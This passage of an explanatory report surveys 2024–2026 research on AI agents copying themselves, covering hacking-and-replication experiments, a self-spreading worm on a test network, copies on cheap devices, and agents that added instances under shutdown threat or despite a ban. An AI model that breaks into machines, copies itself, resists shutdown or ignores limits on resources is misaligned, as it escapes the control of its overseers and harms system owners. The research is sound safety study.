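# Whether self-copying AI agents could outcompete other intelligences, and what follows if their spread cannot be undone

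## What does it mean for an AI system to copy itself, and what is the worry?

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another computer and that copy can do the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The researchers, from Palisade Research, rented four computers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and deliberately left one weakness in each of the last three. They started an AI system on the Canadian machine and gave it a single written instruction. It broke into the American machine, copied itself there, started the copy and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to the one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The copy in India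 was still running when the researchers ended the test, and it could have continued.

Most of the data sent between those machines was one large file containing the model's *weights*, the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has that file can run the model, given enough *compute*, meaning processors and time on them. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line, so that its text triggers actions, step by step, towards a goal. The software, instructions and memory files that turn a model into an agent are called the *scaffold* (some researchers write "harness"). The model in the four-country run was Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download the weights.

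Researchers define self-replication slightly differently. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires a running, separate copy with the same functions as the original, on a machine that the agent can already reach. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the weights, application code and runtime environment to be transferred without human supervision. The Palisade group set a harder task, in which the agent first had to break into the machine. The two most important conditions are that the copy keeps running if the original stops and that it can make further copies, neither of which is true of a weight file lying unused on a disk.

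Software can count as copying itself even if it needs other people's machines and electricity. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that no replicator builds itself from nothing. Viruses use a host cell's machinery, and humans need a mate and amino acids they cannot make. It still matters what an AI copy depends on, because whoever supplies those resources can usually withdraw them.

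### Three things an agent can copy

A *full copy* includes both the weights and the scaffold, as in the four-country run. After the transfer, it needs a suitable machine and power, but nothing from any AI company. Its size is a weakness. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School puts the weight file in such an attack at about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine must have processors that most computers lack. Hintze thinks the expense would make the covert spread of a current large model easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change that.

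A *personality copy* duplicates an agent's instructions and memories but leaves the model's weights where they are. Some agents differ from one another only in the few text files that hold these instructions and memories, perhaps 50 kilobytes in all. Examples are agents that run on OpenClaw, a free scaffold that became popular early in 2026. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the agent rents its model from a company, sending each query over the internet. Copying the files takes about a second, but the copy then needs a server, an account, money to pay for the model, and a company that keeps serving its queries. Pan and colleagues mostly left company-run models out of their tests because, if OpenAI shut down the server behind a model, the original agent and its copy would stop together. This dependence is a real safeguard only as long as the agent cannot switch to another supplier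 or to an open-weight model.

The last possibility is a *substitute*, where an agent installs a different model to continue its task instead of copying its own. Agents that run on Claude or GPT have no access to their own weights, so in Palisade's tests they installed Qwen, together with a scaffold and the instruction. A substitute is as independent as a full copy, and it would keep running if Anthropic or OpenAI cut off the agent that installed it. But it is only as capable as the model it runs on. Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen far more often than Qwen managed to install itself, so a chain of substitutes might start well and falter once Qwen has to make the next copy.

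Hintze also tested a more expensive method, in which a model teaches a newly made "child" model instead of copying a file. He judges this method currently infeasible for large models, both technically and economically.

### How much of the work people do

Human involvement in copying ranges from ordering every copy to having no part at all. In *semi-autonomous copying*, which covers the three middle rows of the table, people supply some part, such as the first instruction, an account or a machine, and the agent does the rest.

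| What people supply | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An order for each copy, and the machine | Installs and starts the copy | An engineer asks an agent to set up one more server |
| A standing task, an account and a budget | Adds copies when the task calls for them | A company lets its agent rent servers as demand grows |
| One first instruction, and machines within reach | Everything afterwards, through several generations | The four-country run by Air and colleagues |
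| An unrelated task, and a machine | Starts copying although nobody asked for it | Trials by Pan and colleagues in which the agent came across signs of a planned shutdown |
| Nothing | Earns money, rents compute, makes copies, adjusts when something fails | Full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) |

Autonomy is different from loss of control. A company whose agent rents its own servers can still shut down every copy. Someone who starts a single copy by hand and then loses track of it has made a *rogue copy*, a running copy that no person or organisation controls, even though the agent had hardly any autonomy.

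AI agents may well copy themselves on a company's behalf before any do so with full autonomy. A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a widely cited essay on the worry, describes a firm that finds its agent earns more than its servers cost. The firm rents more servers and, because setting them up is a chore, lets the agent do that too. The firm can still shut the agent down. The commenter finds this less alarming than full autonomy in that a company is legally responsible for the copies, but more alarming in that every step is ordinary business, so there is no clear point at which anyone would stop it.

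### Where the idea comes from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another like itself. He designed one on paper, as a pattern in a grid of cells that contains a description of itself. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring. Von Neumann wanted machines that could grow more complex over the generations, and the separate description makes this possible because a change in it passes to all descendants. AI weights roughly fit this scheme, since an agent copies the file without reading it and the second computer runs it. But a file copy is exact, so, as Hintze notes, it produces no variation for evolution to act on.

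For decades, self-replication was mainly a topic in mathematics and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. An early statement on AI governance, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), also addressed it. Principle 22 says that AI systems that improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Pan and colleagues cite the principles as a warning that self-replicating, self-improving AI could one day outsmart humanity, but Principle 22 only calls for controls and makes no forecast.

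The concept of ARA comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called a system capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more compute;
- install its weights and scaffold on new machines and improve itself;
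- notice when a strategy fails and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues gave agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude twelve tasks, all of which they thought easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. That result is now dated, but the definition of ARA is still in use. Readers often miss that a system can meet it without being able to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out because they wanted a measure that would still bound the risk if somebody leaked or stole the model's weights.

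In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Jan Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, argued that developers should measure whether a model can copy its own weights to a server outside its owner's control, which he called self-exfiltration. He thought this was the key question in judging the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. An owner who controls a model can take it down, restrict it, move it or delete it. If the model does harm, the owner can stop it on noticing and so limit the damage, but this is no longer possible once the model runs on somebody else's server. The skills in METR's list would matter only after the model had escaped, and Leike expected them to be easier than escaping.

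As Leike acknowledged, his test is of little use for open-weight models, which leave their developer's control on the day of release. For those models, only METR's question still applies. The UK's AI Security Institute later combined the two in one set of tests, *RepliBench*, which divides replication into obtaining the weights, deploying onto new machines, obtaining money or compute, and persisting on those machines without coming back under human control. A model that cannot do these component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to do them in sequence.

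People disagree about how much such tests were meant to predict. Another commenter on *We might be dropping the ball* says that ARA began as a benchmark, something concrete to measure that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a threat in its own right. The 2023 paper only partly supports this, since Kinniment and colleagues were already worried about what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time.

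### The argument in five claims

The worry about self-copying AI is a series of claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

1. AI agents can set up working copies of themselves.
2. Such copying could start without anyone intending it.
3. The copies would multiply faster than people removed them.
4. Once the copies had spread, nobody could recall them.
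5. The copies could outcompete other intelligences: people, other AI systems and other minds.

Any of these claims can be false while others are true. For example, a system may be able to copy itself but never do so unless told to. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (can a system replicate if it tries?) from propensity (does it try?), and their experiment measured capability by instructing the agent to replicate. If agents only ever copied themselves on request, they wouldn't start spreading by accident, but someone could still release them deliberately. A population started by a criminal could grow or die out just like one that began by mistake.

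Whether a population of AI copies grows or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. If ten copies make eight new working copies in total, R is 0.8, and if R stays there the population will die out, however capable each copy is. If R is above 1, the population grows, at least until machines or money run short.

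A population of copies that grows fast can still be possible to recall. It might multiply quickly on the servers of one cloud provider, which then deletes every copy. A few copies that never multiply, on the other hand, might sit forgotten in backups for years. Leike called exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse" because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to find. That reasoning is strongest for the weight file. Running copies could be easier to remove, because they need compute, which costs money and can attract attention.

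The claim that self-copying AI agents could outcompete other intelligences is the largest and the least secure. To outcompete another population is to gain resources or influence at its expense until it is marginal or gone, which takes much more than surviving. Ecologists hold that two species cannot stably share one niche. Hintze cites this principle but says he cannot answer whether AI and humans compete for the same niche. Leike expected an escaped model to become outdated. He thought it would lack the processors, and probably the skill, to keep up with the leading laboratories, and would lose influence as newer models appeared. It might end up in a niche, possibly a criminal one, that paid its computing bills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, imagines something similar, with agents that live off internet infrastructure beyond human control and defensive agents that hunt them like white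 blood cells.

Self-copying agents could therefore persist without outcompeting other intelligences. Computer viruses are a fair model, since for decades they have wasted people's money and time and eroded their trust without displacing anyone. Such agents would still do harm, which would keep adding up if nobody could stop them. UK AISI's range for replicating agents runs from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

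People could also lose out to AI systems that never made an unauthorised copy of themselves. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* compares artificial general intelligence, AI with at least the broad abilities of a person, to a new and more capable species. It lists self-replicating software as one of many disruptions, but in its account people lose control mainly through companies and armies handing decisions to AI because their rivals do.

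Those who expect persistent agents to outcompete other intelligences think it would happen over time. *We might be dropping the ball* argues that once people cannot kill an agent, selection will favour copies that are more capable and better at preserving themselves, and will push them "toward a full takeover eventually". The essay gives a 60% chance that AI with full powers of adaptation, able to hide and to resist shutdown, would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. This is one writer's estimate. For survival to lead to takeover, the copies would also have to vary in ways that their descendants inherit, which exact file copies do not, and improve at least as fast as the AI systems people keep building, with far less compute and while hiding from everyone who wants them gone.

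## Can today's AI systems copy themselves?

Some can, in tests set up to make copying possible. Since late 2024, four research groups have had agents install running models on other machines, so the first of the five claims has far more evidence behind it than the rest. The success rates are hard to compare because the tasks differed. An early agent from Fudan University, which only had to log in to the other machine, made a working copy in nine trials out of ten. The best open-weight agent in Palisade's tests succeeded in a third of its trials, but this is the more impressive result because it had to break into the other machine.

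### Copying to a machine within reach

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported their first successes in December 2024. They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to a scaffold and gave each ten trials. Llama made a working copy of itself in five trials and Qwen in nine, according to Delfi's Estonian news article *Tehisintellekt suudab nüüd ennast kloonida. Eksperdid on mures*. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so the gap between the two models may mean little. The researchers were more struck by how the agents dealt with obstacles. Some shut down other programs in their way, and some restarted the machine to clear a hardware fault.

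In March 2025 the same group published a much larger test, with 32 systems and ten trials each. Pan and colleagues told each agent to replicate itself and gave no advice on how. The agent had a command line, and its target was a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) with only basic software, on a server in the laboratory. It had to get through the login, transfer its weights and code, install whatever the target lacked, and start both the model and the scaffold. A trial counted as a success if both were running on the target and answered queries.

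Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Success rates rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weight file) to 70% for one with 123 billion. They also rose with general ability, and no model that averaged below about 39 on LiveBench, a broad public benchmark, copied itself. The scaffold was also general-purpose. The ability to copy itself seems to come with a model's ordinary competence at computer administration, so developers can't easily leave it out of a model meant to be good at such work.

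These results clashed with what the leading companies had reported. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested o1, o3-mini and Gemini 1.0 on tasks related to replication and concluded that the models could do few of the important ones. Yet most public rankings placed those models well above the ones that succeeded at Fudan. Pan and colleagues suspect that different scaffolds may explain the conflict, but the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Before each command, Fudan's scaffold made the model write down what it understood, what it still lacked, what it had learned and its next three steps.

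That may be part of the explanation, but the tasks also differed. In the Fudan test, acquiring a resource meant getting through the login of a machine the researchers had set aside for the copy. An agent acting on its own would have to find or pay for a machine, and then keep it.

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench to cover those missing steps. It has 86 tasks in 20 families across the four areas described earlier, and the institute tested five leading models on it in 2025, using simulated payment companies and cloud providers where it could. The agents were good at obtaining compute, for example at navigating a cloud provider's website, but worse at installing themselves on that compute and staying there. The institute concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components of it and were improving fast.

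Such scores can overstate what a model could do in practice. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest performer, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, but the measure credits a model if any one of ten attempts works. A real agent might not get ten attempts, since a failed payment or a botched login can lock an account.

By December 2025, success on replication tests run by the UK's AISI had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. In RepliBench, however, models scored well at obtaining compute. The most likely reason for the difference is that a simulated cloud provider is easier to deal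 with than a real one, which checks identities and closes suspicious accounts.

### Breaking in first

In its tests of May 2026, Palisade instructed the agent to break into a named server, obtain login details there and install a full copy of the model and scaffold. Air and colleagues tried 22 versions of this instruction, some of which presented the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation, and ran more than 1,000 experiments. Most took place between two containers on an isolated network. The four-country run was a separate demonstration.

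A run counted as a success once the new copy answered queries. That copy did not have to replicate itself, so the main percentages measure something weaker than full self-replication. They also leave out every run in which the model refused the task, which matters a good deal for some models.

| Model acting as the agent | What it installed | Working copies, refusals left out | Working copies, all runs |
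|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
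| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do. Refusals are weak protection in any case, because Qwen's were inconsistent, rewording the task could get around them, and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model. But GPT-5.4's one-third success rate covers only the runs in which it agreed to try. Across all runs, it succeeded in about one in seven.

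Most of the failed Claude runs failed after the agent had broken into the target. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 broke in every time and started the model in 26 runs, but only six of those models answered a query. Opus 4.6 broke in in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Nearly all the progress in the Claude line between May 2025 and February 2026 was therefore in getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. The open-weight models tended to fail a little earlier, when the agent handed the copying over to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute many of the late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of working memory, and both problems look fixable.

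Chains of copies were much rarer than single copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, when the researchers started each later stage from a saved success from the previous stage. If the stages are independent, a full chain of three would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. The four-country run used a better model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had a measured success rate of one in three. At that rate, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, although the second and third targets differed from the one used to measure the rate. The run therefore proves that a chain can work, but it is weak evidence of how often one would.

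In some runs, the agent worked out without anyone suggesting it that it could download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and did so. A defender who watches only for large files moving between two infected machines would have missed those copies.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

In June 2026 a group led from the University of Toronto tested something closer to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and owners can stop it by repairing the flaws those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could instead work out a separate attack for each machine. They built an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and small connected devices, and gave each one a weakness common in real companies.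 In each of 15 runs, they started one agent and left it alone for seven days.

On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent was seven generations and the average was 5.1, compared with three in Palisade's chain. The worm used an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor, so no AI company could have cut it off.

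The worm installed the weights only on those of the 20 machines that had a graphics processor. On the others it installed just the scaffold, which sent its queries to a machine that had the weights. These scaffold-only machines were thus closer to the personality copies of the previous section, except that they depended on other captured machines instead of a company. If defenders had found and cleaned the few machines with graphics processors, the rest would have had no model to query.

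According to Clark, the worm detected about 80% of the weaknesses, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself successfully after 88% of those exploits, which gives a success rate of roughly 37% from start to finish. The figure for the network as a whole is higher, presumably because the worm had a week and could retry machines it had failed to compromise. Its 88% copying rate is far higher than any that Palisade's Qwen agents achieved, but the Toronto group had supplied ready-made tools for that step.

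The scaffold accounts for much of the result. Guan and colleagues argue that models of this size, which earlier evaluations had dismissed as too weak to matter, reason well enough for the job and mainly lack knowledge. They therefore built a scaffold that gave the model the relevant facts at each step. It also let the worm read new security notices, which helped it exploit three weaknesses made public after the model's training ended. If Guan and colleagues are right, testing a model in a plain scaffold can badly underestimate what the same model can do in a better one. Palisade's rates may be low for the same reason, since it used general-purpose scaffolds not tuned for the task.

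The group made the responsible choice to withhold parts of its method and give the worm no means of hiding. As a result, the published figures are hard to check for now, and nobody knows how the worm would have done against defenders who were looking for it. Every machine on the test network had a known kind of weakness, so the 62% figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for a real company.

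### Household devices

Most computers have far weaker processors than the ones these models ran on. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether copies could run on cheap consumer devices instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives a detailed account. The study consists of separate tests, which much of the press coverage conflated.

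In one test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to install the software needed to run a model on nine types of hardware, from hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. It succeeded on eight.

Another experiment tested whether cheap devices can run a useful model at all. The researchers spread Gemma4-26B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, over 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so this is fewer than 20 words a minute. To set up a model on a new machine, an agent has to generate a lot of text, mostly commands and reasoning. At the speeds they measured, the researchers estimated that this would take Gemma 71 to 150 hours and the smaller Qwen 28 to 51 hours.

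The spreading test ran on eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices, rather than on real TV boxes. The researchers had left a control interface open on each machine. The agent was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters and more than a terabyte of weights. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 was far too big for those machines, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one it reached. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

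So the model that could spread was too large for the devices, which could run only models that did not spread reliably. Switching off the GLM-5.2 server would presumably have stopped the whole process, since Llama could not have carried on alone. No test had the program spread by itself through smart televisions, although Formosa Deportiva's news report *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* describes it doing so.

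Anthropic also estimated the combined output of a large population of this kind. It based the estimate on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million devices, most of them TV boxes, that criminals had hijacked. If each copy of Gemma needed 15 boxes, two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies. Together they would produce as much as roughly 40 H100s, a data-centre chip that is no longer the newest. Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive, which seems fair on those numbers. The researchers reply that a real replicator could use better hardware where it found any, and would not need a model on every device.

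### How much the researchers made easier

In all of these experiments, except some side trials at Fudan, people gave the agent the goal of replicating. The researchers also supplied the targets. Palisade gave its agent the name of the server to attack, and that server had one simple flaw, no defences and a suitable graphics processor. In the four-country run, the researchers arranged the network so that each copy found the next target under the same name.

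The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly criticized the Palisade study partly for using planted flaws. He also told Futurism, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, and that the only new part is copying a language model this way. As far as he knew, nobody had yet done that outside a test.

Air and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They write that real web applications rarely expose login details the way theirs did, and that real networks have monitoring and other layers of defence. They think the main real-world obstacle would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a graphics processor, which they did not test. They reply that other research shows AI agents are getting better at breaking into computers anyway, and that the new part of their work is what happens after the break-in.

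The run-by-run counts support them on that. Opus 4 got in every time but still failed in 34 of 36 runs, so weak targets were not enough to guarantee success. O'Reilly is right that self-copying malware is old, but a classic worm is small and does the same thing everywhere, whereas these agents had to get a very large piece of software that is hard to set up working on a machine they had never seen. However, the tests provide almost no evidence about whether the agents could break in under realistic conditions, so the 81% is not the chance that Claude could take over a company's server.

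Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher about Anthropic's study. He said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, and he called the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also reports Michael Bailey's criticism of the study and judges the threat less novel than it seems.

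Martin's point is fair about the TV boxes, and fairer still about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested a month earlier that AI could hijack the entire internet with a persistent network of captured machines within a year or sooner. Nothing in the October study comes close to supporting that. According to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026), the researchers called their estimate of speed and reach rough because it rested on one type of gadget and one past network of hijacked devices. They also expected such a worm to be slow, and compared it to a swarm of fruit flies that multiplies over days.

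But the charge of exaggeration doesn't apply to the work on better hardware. Four months before Anthropic published, the Toronto group, most of them academics, had shown a single-processor model spreading through a network. Palisade had shown a 27-billion-parameter model copying itself a month before that. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told The Herald that Anthropic's findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work.

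Chandrasekaran thinks criminals who use AI to improve their attacks are a bigger danger at present than AI systems acting on their own, and the experts who commented on Palisade's work for Live Science said much the same. This disagreement is about who would start the copying, so it doesn't change the results on what AI systems can do. A criminal would also make the copying easier by choosing the targets and restarting the chain of copies when it broke.

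### Anthropic's end-of-2026 projection

Anthropic projected that a model with about 30 billion parameters could be capable enough for autonomous replication by the end of 2026, and expected small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon after. The projection extends small models' past rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability, so it holds only if that rate continues. The necessary level is presumably close to GLM-5.2's, since The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the simplified test.

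In one sense, the projection had already come true when Anthropic made it. Qwen3.6-27B is under the 30-billion-parameter mark, and in May it broke into a server and installed its own weights there in a third of the runs it did not refuse. It had help that Anthropic's small models lacked, above all a powerful processor on each machine and a scaffold that divided the work between two agents. This shows that there is no single "necessary level", because how capable a model must be depends on the scaffold and the target. Any date for reaching that level therefore depends on how one defines it.

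A smooth trend in general ability is also a poor guide to self-copying. Fudan's results suggest that better models copy themselves more often, but Palisade's suggest that they improve in jumps. Claude's success rate rose from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart, while GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5, with no successes in 85 compliant runs. Progress this uneven is hard to predict to within a few months. Chris Canal, in Bonifacic's article, would have expected the ability to arrive in summer 2027.

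By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completing Anthropic's sequence unaided. The one notable later experiment on self-replication, run by Hintze in November, tested models that train their own offspring. Those models had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B is more than 20,000 times larger than the largest of them. The experiment is much more relevant to evolution than to whether a current system could spread.

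TV boxes will still be slow even if a suitable small model appears before the new year. A copy that needs days to set up the next one, and must move many gigabytes to do it, gives the owner or the internet provider plenty of time to notice. So although it seems quite likely that a model of this size will soon pass Anthropic's test on a decent processor, a self-sustaining population of copies on household devices by the end of 2026 looks very unlikely.

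### Outside the laboratory

AI agents have already got into real systems without permission. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had done so during security testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made a similar disclosure. In an earlier incident, an Anthropic model found and used real flaws to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Air and colleagues point out that this escape involved no transfer of weights and no replication, and Axios does not report any copying in the July cases.

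Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, thinks that a run of "breakout events" within half a year has ended any doubt about whether such worms are possible, according to the report carried by Formosa Deportiva. He has a point about plausibility. In the incidents, agents got into systems that nobody had weakened for the purpose, which Palisade's tests did not cover, and in the laboratory experiments, agents copied themselves. But nobody has publicly documented an agent doing both in one go outside a test, and the step between them, finding a machine that can run the model, still has the least evidence. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

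The table sets out how far the evidence reached by early December 2026.

| Ability | Shown? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Install a running copy of itself on a machine it can log in to | Yes, many times | Pan and colleagues: 11 of 32 systems |
| Break into a weak machine and install its own weights there | Yes | Air and colleagues: 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, refusals left out |
| Continue for several generations without help | Yes, on networks with planted weaknesses | Three generations in Palisade's chain; up to seven for Guan and colleagues |
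| Run a mid-sized model on cheap household devices | Yes, but extremely slowly | 0.39 tokens a second on 15 TV boxes, as Tom's Hardware reports |
| Spread across household devices with a model that fits on them | No | GLM-5.2 directed the test from a separate server |
| Copy Claude's or GPT's own weights to a captured machine | No | Both installed Qwen in Palisade's tests |
| Find suitable machines on the open internet | Not tested | Air and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle |
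| Replicate against monitoring and active defenders | No | Palisade's targets had no defensive layers |
| Obtain real compute and keep it for long periods | No | Transformer: the UK institute thought success in real conditions unlikely in December 2025 |
| Self-replicate outside a test | No public case | The 2026 incidents involved unauthorised access, with no reported copying |

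## How could AI systems start copying themselves by accident?

Here, copying counts as accidental if nobody who built the agent, ran it or gave it instructions intended it, even if the agent copied itself on purpose. For example, if a company tells an agent to keep a website running and the agent makes forty copies of itself to do so, the copying is accidental as long as nobody responsible for the agent intended it.

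An AI agent can copy itself by accident only if three conditions hold at once. It must be able to set up a working copy. It must have a reason to, which can be anything that makes a copy useful for its task and need not involve a wish to survive. And it must have access to a machine that can run the copy, either because someone granted it or because the agent broke in. Most agents don't meet all three conditions. For example, an agent that fixes spreadsheet formulas has no use for a second copy, and a customer-service chatbot has no access to a machine that could run one. Tests in which researchers told agents to copy themselves mostly measured ability, because the researchers supplied the reason and much of the access.

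### Copying to get a job done

Companies that run online services add capacity when demand rises. If the service is an AI agent that manages its own capacity, adding capacity means copying itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) based two tests on this situation in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, where one ordinary command starts more instances of a program, and the instructions in both tests didn't mention copying.

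In the first test, the agent had to keep its response times acceptable while requests piled up. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the agent to free resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The group tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 21 versions, and gave each version ten trials per test. For some of the models, the table shows how many of the ten trials led to self-copying and how many led to more copies than the job required.

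| Model | Heavy load: copied itself | Heavy load: too many copies | Shutdown threat: copied itself | Shutdown threat: too many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 21 versions (out of 210 trials) | 157 | 71 | 131 | 67 |

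Excess copying rose most in Claude Sonnet 4. Under heavy load it added exactly two copies every time, which was just enough, but under threat of shutdown it made too many in nine trials out of ten. Much of the copying under threat of shutdown was also futile, because agents added instances to the group that was being shut down. The researchers counted an escape when an agent started a separate group with enough instances to carry on, which happened in only 25 of the 210 trials.

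The company-run models made personality copies, and the open-weight models made full copies. A single command to the cluster could start either kind, so these tests required far less skill than Palisade's.

The experiments also come close to prompting the agents to copy themselves. In the heavy-load test, adding copies was the intended solution. In the shutdown test, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent had made its separate group. The instructions said that the agent "must take appropriate measures", and at each step the scaffold allowed it only to run a command or declare the job finished, so it could not ask a person. The 157 successes therefore show little more than that these models can run a cluster. The same concern applies to side trials at Fudan, in which agents copied themselves after coming across signs of a planned shutdown. It is weaker there because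 the agents had been given an unrelated task.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a simplified scenario is the only way to isolate what causes the copying, and they compare their tests to crash tests. They add that many individual developers do give agents this kind of control over their own clusters. They also mention, without details, a misconfigured agent that added instances to a user's cluster indefinitely. The comparison seems right, but it also means that the tests don't measure how often such copying happens in practice, just as crash tests don't measure how often cars crash.

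Two of the results hold up better. One is that agents made more copies than the job needed, which nothing in the instructions called for. With identical instructions, Qwen2.5-72B made too many copies in every heavy-load trial and Claude Sonnet 4 made too many in none, so the difference must come from the models.

The other comes from a variant in which the researchers told four models not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources, which ruled out copying and left the agents no permitted way to do their job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in nine trials to two. But Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still copied itself in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. (According to the paper's text, the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results contradict this for Sonnet 4.)

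The evidence that agents copy themselves in order to survive is much weaker. In another variant, the researchers kept the ban and warned the agent that another agent would replace it if it failed. They concluded that survival pressure can override a rule, based on o4-mini copying itself in three trials instead of two.

The paper's headline, that over half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, also needs careful reading. It probably refers to the 11 of 21 versions that made too many copies at least once under threat of shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the same Shanghai laboratory, put most of the same 18 models in its green zone for self-replication, meaning they are fit for routine use with monitoring. It put only some reasoning models in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger precautions.

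### Agents in conflict

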